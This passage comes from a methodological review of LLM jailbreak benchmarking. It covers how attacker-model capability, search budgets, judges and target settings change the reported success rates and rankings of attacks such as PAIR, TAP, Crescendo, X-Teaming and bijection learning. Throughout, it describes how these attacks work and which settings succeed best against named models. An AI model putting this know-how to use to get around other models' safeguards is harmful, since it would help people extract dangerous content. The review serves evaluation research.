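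The correlation was strongest for the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, and weaker for science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion. The correlation is limited evidence for this, because models that do well on one part of the test tend to do well on all of it, and multiple-choice questions about psychology don't measure persuasive ability.

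Some of the trend may come from the experiment's design. To save money, the Crescendo runs excluded the weakest attackers, and the TAP runs against closed targets used only the strongest. The analysis takes the best result for each pair, and strong attackers sometimes had more attacks to take it from. With PAIR alone, the correlation was still clear, at 0.67 on a subset of the pairs and 0.62 on ClearHarm, a different set of requests.

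### The capability gap

Attackers did well as long as they were at least about as capable as the target, and success fell quickly once the target was ahead. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues first transform each MMLU-Pro score, written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The transformation stretches both ends of the scale, so that going from 89% to 99% counts for more than going from 20% to 30%. The capability gap δ is the attacker's transformed score minus the target's:

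δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is 0 for equally capable models and negative when the target is ahead. For each target, they then fit a straight line to the transformed success rates:

logit(ASR) = k × δ + b

The success rate therefore follows an S-shaped curve. The slope k describes how much a better attacker helps, and b sets the success rate when the attacker and target are equally capable.

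Take Qwen2.5 72B as the target. Its score is 0.63, and its fitted values are k = 2.05 and b = 2.83. Vicuna-13B as the attacker has a score of 0.25, so

δ = logit(0.25) − logit(0.63) = −1.10 − 0.53 = −1.63

logit(ASR) = 2.05 × (−1.63) + 2.83 = −0.51

which corresponds to a success rate of 37%. The same calculation for two other attackers gives the rest of this table.

| Attacker model | MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
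|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.25 | −1.63 | 37% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.40 | −0.94 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.62 | −0.04 | 94% |

(Removing the refusals from the attacking copy of Qwen2.5 lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.62.) Replacing one old default attacker with the other nearly doubles the predicted success rate, and an attacker from the target's own generation succeeds on almost every goal.

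The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B do not follow the general pattern. Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B have almost the same MMLU-Pro score, but with Qwen2.5 72B as the attacker, the fitted curves predict a success rate of 93% against Vicuna-7B and only 12% against Llama 2 7B. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 is protected by its excessive refusals, and that Llama 3 8B's training may have included attacks. Later Llama models follow the general pattern.

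These exceptions are a problem for other studies because Llama 2 is one of the standard targets. Researchers who test better attackers only on Llama 2 could easily conclude that the attacker hardly matters.

The curves are also less reliable for the targets that matter most today. The curve accounts for 79% of the variation in success rates for Qwen2.5 72B, but only 29% for o3. Every curve also includes a data point for sending the request unaltered. The researchers treat this as an imaginary attacker with a score of about 0.11, the level of random guessing. It gets one attempt while the real attackers get up to 25, which probably makes the curves somewhat too steep.

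Panfilov and colleagues use the overall trend to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. I would put little weight on the numbers in that forecast. They calculate it with b = −0.79, but the values of b they list for individual targets, excluding the four exceptions, have a median of 1.23. When attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 31% with b = −0.79 and 77% with b = 1.23. They do not explain the difference.

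### Does the in-loop judge matter as much?

Many attacks use an expensive model such as GPT-4 as the in-loop judge. To test whether this is worth the money, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and changed only the in-loop judge for each.

More capable in-loop judges agreed more closely with HarmBench's classifier. They helped select better prompts but did not lead the attacker to write better ones. When the classifier scored all 25 attempts for each goal, the success rate was almost the same whichever judge had guided the search. The choice of judge made a difference only when the classifier scored just the attempt that the judge had ranked highest.

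This fits the evidence that PAIR makes little use of feedback. The result also depends on letting every search run to the end, as Panfilov and colleagues did. The original PAIR stops at the first reported success, so a lenient judge inside the loop can still lower its success rate by ending the search too early.

For PAIR with a fixed number of attempts, money is better spent on the attacker model than on the in-loop judge. However, both attackers in this test were weak, and a more capable one might benefit more from good feedback. The result also may not apply to TAP, which uses the in-loop judge's scores to choose which prompts the attacker model develops further.

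### Old attackers and new targets

The capability gap is a problem for anyone who uses a toolkit today with an old default attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues found no success rate above 20% once the gap was below −3.5. Vicuna-13B would reach that gap against a target that scores about 92% on MMLU-Pro, and Mixtral against one that scores about 96%.

A low rate measured this way is accurate only for someone whose best available attacker is a small model from 2023, and real attackers can download far better ones. It doesn't show that PAIR no longer works or that the new model is very safe. OpenRT's test is more realistic because it uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to attack models from 2025.

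The problem also affects comparisons over time. Suppose a developer tests each new model with PAIR, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker, and the success rate falls from 60% to 10% over three generations. Better safety training could explain the fall, but so could the growing capability gap between Vicuna and the targets, even if the developer did nothing about safety. A test with a fixed attacker also misses changes in the threat, because a new model with public weights can be harder to attack and still give everyone a better attacker to use against older models.

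Using the newest model as the attacker doesn't fully solve the problem, because that model may refuse to write attack prompts. GPT-3.5 came last among the attackers in the PAIR paper, which illustrates this risk. Benchmarks should at least report how many attempts produced a usable prompt, but few of them do.

Even the direction of the gap can vary, as it does between EasyJailbreak's two usage examples for PAIR.

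### Is a weak attacker still fair for ranking attacks?

Someone who only wants to know whether TAP is better than PAIR might not mind a weak attacker model. Both attacks would use the same weak model, so their success rates would be too low but their order would be right.

Using Vicuna-13B, a weak attacker model, seems to have produced the right ranking of TAP and PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues used it for both attacks. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests and PAIR on 60%. Against Claude 3 Opus, the rates were 60% and 24%. Panfilov and colleagues tested a much wider range of attackers and also found TAP the most effective of their four attacks overall.

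It would do so in general only if a stronger attacker model helped every attack about equally. In terms of the fitted lines, the attacks would need similar slopes. Take two imaginary attacks:

A: logit(ASR) = δ

B: logit(ASR) = 2δ + 1

When the attacker model is weaker than the target, at a capability gap of −2, attack A succeeds on 12% of goals and attack B on 5%. When the two models are equally capable, A succeeds on 50% and B on 73%. The attacks have equal success rates at a gap of −1, so A would rank higher in a benchmark run below that gap and B would rank higher above it.

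Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve for each attack and found that the more effective attacks had steeper curves. Such differences in slope can change how attacks rank, and Crescendo may be an example. Its creators reported strong results with GPT-4 as the attacker model, but in this study it did worse overall than PAIR and TAP when all three had the same attacker models and similar budgets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the original results to GPT-4, which is plausible, but they did not run Crescendo with GPT-4 to check.

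Xu and colleagues found direct evidence of unequal gains when they tested weaker and stronger attack settings against weaker and stronger targets. The table gives their results for Vicuna-13B with a safety prompt, as judged by GPT-4. MaliciousInstruct is a second set of 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | Attacker model | Budget | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 60 | 18% | 16% |
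| PAIR | GPT-4 | 100 | 80% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 76% | 51% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-4 | 500 | 76% | 63% |

With the weaker attacker models, AutoDAN beats PAIR by 58 points on AdvBench and 35 on MaliciousInstruct. When both attacks use GPT-4 as the attacker model, PAIR is ahead on both datasets. This reversal makes sense because PAIR's attacker model writes every prompt, while AutoDAN's only varies the starting prompts.

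The budgets increased when the attacker models changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker model. But the larger budget probably doesn't explain PAIR's gain. With Vicuna-13B as the attacker, raising the budget from 20 to 60 increased the AdvBench rate only from 16% to 18%, and Xu and colleagues found no upward trend in a separate test with budgets from 20 to 100. AutoDAN's budget grew fivefold, which if anything should have favoured AutoDAN.

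The judge is a more serious complication because GPT-4 both wrote PAIR's prompts and scored the results. Under phrase matching, the stronger settings raise PAIR from 26% to 86% on AdvBench and AutoDAN from 84% to 92%, so AutoDAN still scores higher. Whether the order reverses therefore depends on the judge, but PAIR gains far more than AutoDAN under both judges.

Against the most robust target tested, Llama 2 13B with a safety prompt, both attacks scored 0% on AdvBench at every setting under the GPT-4 judge. A benchmark with only that target would not have shown the effect.

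So a fixed weak attacker is reasonable for comparing attacks that use their attacker model similarly, such as PAIR and TAP, but not for a table that also includes AutoDAN or GCG. GCG gains nothing from a better attacker model, so an old default will tend to favor attacks that search for a string of tokens over those that write in plain language. Running the plain-language attacks with both a weak and a strong attacker model would show whether the ranking holds, and would take much less compute than most of the searches already in these benchmarks.

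## How default settings and search budgets change the ranking

Someone who runs PAIR has to choose how many prompts to try, how to divide them between separate searches and which instructions to give the attacker model. Most users keep the defaults. These settings can change which of two attacks ranks higher, even when the target, judge and attacker model stay the same.

### What the settings control

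A tester who may send the bookseller's chatbot twelve prompts can search for a jailbreak in very different ways. She could try twelve unrelated openings, send one opening and revise it eleven times, or hold three conversations of four turns each.

| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | How many separate searches the attack runs for each goal | 30 in PAIR's standard setting |
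| Rounds | How many prompts each search may send, one after another | 3 in PAIR's standard setting |
| Optimisation steps | How often a gradient or genetic search updates its candidates | 500 for GCG in the PAIR paper |
| Retries | How often a multi-turn attack may reword a message that failed | Up to 10 per turn for Crescendo in one benchmark |
| Restarts | How often a multi-turn attack may abandon a conversation and begin another | Up to 10 strategies for X-Teaming in the same benchmark |
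| Template | The fixed text around the goal, or the standing instructions to the attacker model | PAIR's three templates: role-play, logical appeal and authority |

PAIR's maximum number of prompts is its number of streams multiplied by its number of rounds. Results labelled "PAIR" can come from different search budgets. Chao and colleagues allowed 90 prompts, EasyJailbreak allows 25 by default, and Nguyen and colleagues allowed only 3 × 3 = 9 in their eight-attack comparison.

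The template can matter as much as the number of prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) gives the example of CodeAttack, which presents a request as a programming task. Its success rate on Claude 2 was 24% when the task was in Python and 74% when it was in Go.

### Equal responses, unequal work

The number of target responses is an easy budget to set because every attack has to query the target, but it doesn't include the work an attack does between responses.

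Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

An attack that only fills in a template makes the target generate one response per try. For a response of 250 tokens, that takes 2 × N × 250 operations. In their version of GCG, each step tests 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which they count as three more passes. Each of these 131 passes covers roughly 100 tokens, and then the target generates its response. The total is

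2 × N × (131 × 100 + 250) = 2 × N × 13,350

or about 53 times as much work for the target as one try with a template. (Neither figure includes the judge.)

Ehghaghi and colleagues gave three attacks the same limit of ten responses per request. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Success rate within 10 responses | Average computation to reach 50% success |
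|---|---|---|
| JailBroken (templates) | 94% | 22.8 trillion FLOPs |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 trillion FLOPs |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 trillion FLOPs |

With equal numbers of responses, GCG needed more than ten times as much computation as PAIR to reach 50%. A full run of GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, depending on the target, while each of the other two attacks took an hour or less.

Researchers count queries differently. Chao and colleagues report 256,000 queries for GCG, a figure that includes every candidate suffix it tested. Ehghaghi and colleagues count only the responses, so their ten steps make ten queries. Chao and colleagues' method would count those steps as 1,280 queries.

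FLOPs provide a common measure of computation, but studies that use it disagree about which attacks are more efficient. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares four kinds of attack and finds that prompt-based methods use computation more efficiently than optimisation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) also counts FLOPs and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Averaged over ten open models, the random-search attack that led JailbreakBench succeeded on 89% of requests, GCG on 28% and PAIR on 13%.

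The settings may explain part of this disagreement. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped GCG after ten steps, compared with 500 in the PAIR paper, so they tested only the start of its search. Boreiko and colleagues mostly used HarmBench's settings and gave every target model a safety prompt, which may well have lowered PAIR's success rate. The most successful attack in their comparison relies on a handwritten template, so its 89% success rate doesn't show how well optimisation works alone.

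Fang and colleagues keep each attack's own settings in *Jailbreak Foundry* and plot its success rate against its average number of tokens per query. PAIR used many tokens, while ReNeLLM, which rewords a goal and nests it in another task, had a competitive success rate with far fewer. The plot lets readers compare token use without forcing a common budget on every attack. But if a query means a single call, an attack that makes thousands of short calls would appear to use few tokens.

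### How DeepInception and rewriting changed places

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks, DeepInception and rewriting, by changing their settings. Both attacks targeted Vicuna-7B, and Qwen3-30B scored the responses using the StrongREJECT rubric. In the main benchmark, DeepInception got one response per goal, while rewriting ran five separate searches. The follow-up gave DeepInception five responses to the same prompt and cut rewriting to a single search.

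| Attack | Original settings | Success rate | Revised settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |

Rewriting went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 points behind. The experiment used only 50 requests and ran each version once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

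The revised settings limited both attacks to five responses, but they also removed four of rewriting's five starting points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, so DeepInception's lead under these settings may not mean that it is the better attack.

A rough calculation suggests that the lost searches matter a great deal. If one search succeeds on 16% of goals and the searches are independent, five of them would succeed on

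1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 = 58%

which is close to the 64% that rewriting scored with five searches. Its fall is about what we should expect from running one search instead of five. The same calculation predicts 85% for DeepInception with five responses, well above the 66% it scored. Extra responses probably helped less than the formula predicts because some requests are much harder than others.

There is also some doubt about how many responses the judge scored in the follow-up. In the main benchmark, rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per goal, but only the last one from each search was eligible for the final score, so the judge chose from five responses for rewriting and one for DeepInception. If the follow-up kept this rule, the judge had one response from rewriting and five from DeepInception, which reverses the imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues describe both attacks as having up to five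 candidates, which suggests that they changed the rule, but they don't say so.

A better test would run rewriting as five searches of one round each, which would keep its starting points within the same limit. Rewriting would still need more computation than DeepInception, because Vicuna has to write each rephrasing and check the replies for refusals.

### Rankings from 1 to 100 responses

Any single budget favours some attacks over others. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead reports success at every budget from 1 to 100 responses per goal. Every response an attack draws from the target counts towards the budget, including refusals and warm-up attempts. The table gives averages over five targets on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with Qwen2.5 7B as the attacker model and Llama Guard 4 as the judge.

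| Attack | 1 response | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| GPTFUZZER | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
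| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changes. Best-of-N, which randomly changes a request's spelling, trails TAP by nine points at five responses but leads it by seven at 100. Rainbow Teaming, which builds an archive of varied prompts, rises from sixth to third. PAIR starts last, reaches third at five responses and ends sixth.

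To see how much these figures depend on the choice of requests, He and colleagues repeatedly resampled a similar set of HarmBench results. The general shape of the curves stayed the same, although some attacks were too close to separate at a given budget. This check can't measure how much the results would change if someone ran the attacks again.

PAIR's figures also illustrate why a shared budget doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. PAIR apparently used its whole budget revising one line of attack, since He and colleagues list a limit of 100 rounds and no parallel streams. Chao and colleagues recommend many short searches instead. Long searches tend to get stuck, which may explain PAIR's slow improvement after ten responses. The 0.8% after one response is harder to explain, because first prompts did well in the original tests. Perhaps this version uses its first call differently.

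CodeAttack uses eight fixed templates and no attacker model, and it succeeded on 91.2% of goals with at most eight responses per goal. Every attack in the table except ReNeLLM did worse, even with 100 responses per goal.

ReNeLLM's lead looks less impressive once calls to its attacker model are counted. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one response per goal to reach a 60% success rate but called the attacker model 17.5 times on average, while PAIR needed 13 responses but only 7.1 attacker calls. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed four responses and 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 responses and 20.0 attacker calls. ReNeLLM makes so many calls because its attacker model has to try again whenever a filter finds that a rewritten prompt no longer looks harmful. The number of responses would matter most to someone whose account might be suspended for suspicious queries, but someone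 testing their own model could care more about total computation.

The judge is a larger concern because Llama Guard 4 decides both when each attack stops and whether it succeeded, so false successes can build up as the budget grows. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, so some of that attack's rise in this table may be due to judging errors.

ReNeLLM's lead also doesn't extend to every newer model. In a separate test with 20 responses per goal and GPT-4o as the judge, TAP beat ReNeLLM 50% to 31% on GPT-5 and 43% to 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but ReNeLLM led 54% to 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

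### Five multi-turn attacks under stricter rules

Multi-turn attacks have more settings than most others, because they also need rules for when to reword a message or start a new conversation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, changing the budget and the judge separately and then together. Qwen2.5 32B was the attacker model throughout.

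Crescendo writes each message based on the conversation so far. Chain of Attack plans its messages in advance and checks whether the replies are getting closer to the goal. Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless request and escalates in small steps. ActorBreaker builds a conversation around an "actor" related to the topic, and X-Teaming first generates a persona and a plan.

Each conversation could have up to five turns. The original budgets, which Zhang and colleagues based on the attacks' own papers, allowed an attack up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allowed 10 exchanges and no restarts.

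| Attack | Original budget | Limited budget | Its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 10 retries per turn | 3 retries per turn | Score from 1 to 5 |
| Chain of Attack | Best of 3 planned conversations | 1 planned conversation | Yes or no |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 3 planned conversations, merged | 1 planned conversation | Yes or no |
| ActorBreaker | 5 actors | 1 actor | Score from 1 to 5 |
| X-Teaming | 10 strategies | 1 strategy | Score from 1 to 5 |

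Each attack's self-reported success rate came from that attack's own judge. The stricter rate counted only responses that passed all three judges: the scoring judge, Chain of Attack's judge and Foot-in-the-Door's judge. The next table gives all four combinations for GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
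|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first, while Chain of Attack falls from 92.5% to 44.7% and Foot-in-the-Door from 86.8% to 17.6%. The middle columns show that these two falls come mostly from the change of judge. When each attack kept its own judge, the smaller budget lowered Chain of Attack's score by 12 points and Foot-in-the-Door's by 7.5. The smaller budget alone lowered ActorBreaker's score by 34 points.

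Crescendo ranks first only with both the limited budget and all three judges. With the limited budget and each attack's own judge, Chain of Attack still leads. With the original budget and all three judges, X-Teaming leads, and the same is true on the other three targets.

| Attack | GPT-5, original budget | GPT-5, limited | Llama 3 70B, original | Llama 3 70B, limited | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, limited |
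|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 37.7% | 25.2% | 79.3% | 59.1% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 19.0% | 18.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 20.8% | 11.3% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 25.8% | 10.7% | 37.1% | 17.6% | 29.6% | 18.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 12.0% | 7.6% | 23.3% | 28.9% | 25.2% | 22.6% |

The figures in this table include only results on which the three judges agree. When the budget shrinks, Crescendo overtakes X-Teaming on GPT-4o and both Llama models, but not on GPT-5.

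Some attacks did slightly better with the smaller budget. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's self-reported rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, and Foot-in-the-Door's stricter rate on Llama 3 70B rose from 23.3% to 28.9%. Fewer retries could occasionally help by moving a conversation forward sooner, but random variation between runs is the more likely explanation. If so, Crescendo's lead of 7.5 points on GPT-4o and 4.4 on Llama 3 70B could disappear in a second run.

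### Do the stricter rules favour some designs?

The limited budget favours attacks that rely on one good conversation. A five-turn conversation uses half of the ten exchanges. Because restarts are banned, X-Teaming can use only one of its ten strategies and ActorBreaker only one of its five actors, although trying several approaches is central to both designs. Crescendo loses only some of its retries.

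The limited budget is still a valid test of how well an attack does with little access to the target, and Crescendo seems to be good at that. But someone who can hold ten conversations would learn more from the original budgets, where X-Teaming leads under the stricter judging. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared how Crescendo and X-Teaming write prompts, with the same rules for revising and retrying. Crescendo's method reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more gradually until the two were about level.

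The count of exchanges also seems to leave out some queries. Chain of Attack compares each reply with one the target gives without seeing the earlier conversation, and Foot-in-the-Door tests its opening message on the target before the attack begins. Zhang and colleagues removed Foot-in-the-Door's test from a later experiment because it bypassed the framework and queried the target directly. In the main comparison, both attacks may therefore have received more than ten responses from the target.

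Requiring three judges to agree favors attacks that use a strict judge to decide when to stop. Foot-in-the-Door uses its own, lenient judge, so it often stops early at a response that the other judges reject. Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming use the scoring judge, which is generally the strictest of the three, and continue until a response passes it, before the other two judges evaluate that response.

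Foot-in-the-Door's results fit this explanation. Its stricter rate on GPT-4o is 17.6% with either budget, so the extra exchanges seem not to have helped. Zhang and colleagues also chose the scoring judge for Crescendo themselves, so part of its good result under unanimous judging comes from that choice. Running Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door with the scoring judge inside the loop would show how much of their drop comes from stopping early.

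None of this makes the self-reported rates reliable. Of Foot-in-the-Door's responses, even Chain of Attack's judge passed fewer than half as many as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Requiring all three judges to agree is a reasonable way to reduce false positives, but it also rejects any real success that one judge misses. The judges are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so they probably share some errors, and Zhang and colleagues did not check their verdicts against human labels.

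They also swapped parts between the attacks, with GPT-4o as the target and a limit of 20 exchanges. Replacing Crescendo's way of writing prompts with another attack's lowered its success rate substantially, while changing the rules for revising and retrying had a more moderate effect. These results are better evidence for Crescendo's design than its ranking is, because the budget and judge stayed the same.

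### Variant Sensitivity and Union Coverage

If results depend this much on settings, a paper that reports only the best setting leaves out a lot. Maple and colleagues propose two further figures. One is the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

Variant Sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

The mean is over all the settings tested. The result is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one setting breaks.

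They ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests in nine settings, combining each of its three templates with one, two or three rounds. Every setting used a single stream, with Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker model and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. These are the results for Mistral-7B.

| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
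| Authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| Mean | 20% | 40% | 59% |
| Union of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best setting scores 69% and the mean of all nine is 39.7%, so

Variant Sensitivity = (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425

Maple and colleagues conclude that 69% doesn't represent PAIR's typical performance. That is true of the nine settings together, but most of the spread comes from mixing budgets. Everyone expects one round to do worse than three. With three rounds only, the mean is 59%:

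Variant Sensitivity = (69 − 59) / 69 = 0.145

It is also low with one round (0.167) and two (0.149). On Qwen3-0.6B, the other target, it falls from 0.312 over all nine settings to about 0.11 with three rounds. So the template matters, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

Variant Sensitivity also depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding three templates that never work would raise PAIR's score without changing how PAIR performs at any other setting. Adding several near-copies of its best setting could lower the score. The measure is therefore most useful when every setting has the same budget and the researchers chose the settings in advance.

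### Why a union needs a control

PAIR's Union Coverage on Mistral-7B is 88%, compared with 69% for its best single setting. Maple and colleagues take this as evidence that the templates complement each other by succeeding on different requests.

But combining three templates also triples the number of attempts. Each template sends up to three prompts per request, so the 69% comes from at most three prompts and the 88% from up to nine. Running the authority template three times would also use up to nine prompts. If its chance of success were the same for every request and each run were independent, at least one of the three runs would succeed on 97% of requests. The real figure would be lower because requests differ in difficulty, but it could easily be 88%. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using different templates.

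The published rates give some reason for doubt. Suppose each template's successes fell on requests at random, with no connection to the other templates' successes. With one round each, the union would be

1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%

The observed union is 48%. With three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, compared with an observed 88%. The templates' successes overlap about as much as they would by chance, or slightly more. We would expect this overlap if the success of each attempt were largely a matter of luck, in which case repeating the best template would work at least as well as switching templates.

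The table also allows a comparison between two ways of using up to three prompts. Trying each of the three templates for one round breaks 48% of requests. Three rounds of a single template break 59% on average, and 69% with the authority template. On Qwen3-0.6B, trying each template once breaks 66%, and three rounds of the authority template break 75%. This isn't the control described above, because the attacker uses earlier replies to revise later prompts. Still, anyone limited to three prompts would have done better to keep revising within one template than to try all three.

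The six settings with fewer than three rounds add nothing to Union Coverage on either target. It is 88% on one target and 93% on the other, whether computed over all nine settings or only the three with three rounds. This would happen if the shorter settings were earlier stages of the longer runs, in which case the experiment has three distinct variants rather than nine.

*Depth, Not Breadth* compares two kinds of variation in attacks on a defended Llama 3.1 8B, using a hundred queries for each. One raised the success rate from 4.7% to 67.0%, while the other raised it by only 3.0 points. The difference must come from the kind of variation rather than the number of attempts.

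Repeating a variant many times can take a lot of compute, but researchers may be able to estimate the result from a shorter run. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a distribution of success probabilities instead of a single average, to account for differences in difficulty. From 100 samples, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 samples with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The distribution-based method suits attacks that sample repeatedly, but it might not work for an attack such as PAIR that revises its prompts.

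An equally useful control is to send the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this for every attack that makes several attempts.

Despite these problems, Union Coverage is useful to developers deciding which weaknesses to fix, because they want to know every request for which an attack succeeds under any tested setting, whatever the reason. However, a paper that uses a union to claim that variety itself makes an attack stronger needs a control.

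### When the best setting switches the attack off

Maple and colleagues' second example is bijection learning, an attack that uses examples in the prompt to teach the target a simple code and then makes the request in that code. The researchers varied how many letters the code leaves unchanged (six values from 0 to 26) and how many teaching examples the prompt contains (six values from 1 to 10). They collected one response to each of 100 requests at each of the 36 settings.

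| Target | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The best setting for every target leaves all 26 letters of the English alphabet unchanged. By the paper's definition, the code at this setting changes nothing, so the target receives the request in plain text after some teaching examples. The paper doesn't mention this or report how often the targets answer the requests without any attack. A high rate for plain text would not be surprising, since a Mistral 7B model answered 46% of unaltered requests in HarmBench's tests.

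Without that row of the results, bijection learning looks like a much weaker attack.

| Target | Best setting, all 36 | Best setting, 30 with a real code | Union Coverage, all 36 | Union Coverage, 30 with a real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 28% | 100% | At least 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 4% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 8% | 43% | 16% |

For Mistral-7B, the six plain-text settings alone succeed on 95 of the 100 requests. These settings differ only in the number of teaching examples, so trying all six is close to making the same request six times. The remaining 30 settings add successes on the other five requests.

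Variant Sensitivity hardly registers the change. For Mistral-7B, the mean of the 30 remaining settings is 6%, and the measure is

(28 − 6) / 28 = 0.786

compared with 0.803 before. The best success rate fell by almost two thirds, but the measure stayed nearly the same because the mean fell too. Neither of the proposed figures would alert a reader that the best setting appears to turn the encoding off. The full grid of results does, and Maple and colleagues deserve credit for publishing it.

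## How the target's settings change the result

Even with no attack, a target model's settings can change how it answers a harmful request. The same model may refuse a request under one system prompt and answer it under another, but most success rates come from a single setup.

### Who controls which setting

| Setting | What it does | On the tester's own computer | Through a commercial interface |
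|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The tester writes it or leaves it out | The tester can often add one, but the provider may have its own |
| Chat template | Marks where instructions, requests and replies begin and end | The tester can change it | The provider applies it out of sight |
| Sampling controls | Set how random the replies are | All adjustable | Some may be fixed or missing |
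| Response length | Cuts off long replies | Adjustable | Adjustable up to a maximum |
| Model version | Determines the weights and their numerical precision | Stays the same until the tester changes it | The provider can update or withdraw it |
| Filters | Block some requests or replies | None unless the tester adds them | The provider may run filters that the tester can't switch off |

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested 82 models from 24 providers through an online service. It counted empty replies and blocks by the provider as refusals. This makes sense for judging a whole service, but the resulting rate doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused. The paper also notes that providers have since deprecated some of the tested versions.

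Running a model locally doesn't give complete control either. Chouldechova and colleagues used a setting that should always pick the most likely next token, but Llama 2 sometimes gave slightly different answers to the same request. They suspect the differences came from low-precision arithmetic and the way their software split the model across several graphics cards.

Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the effect of response length in HarmBench's tests to the judge, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

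### How temperature works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose someone asks the bookseller's chatbot to name the murderer, and only two first words are plausible. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 99% and "The" has 1%. At 0.8, the probability of "The" falls to 0.3%, and at 2.0 it rises to 9%. At 0, the software picks the most likely word, so the reply always starts with "Sorry".

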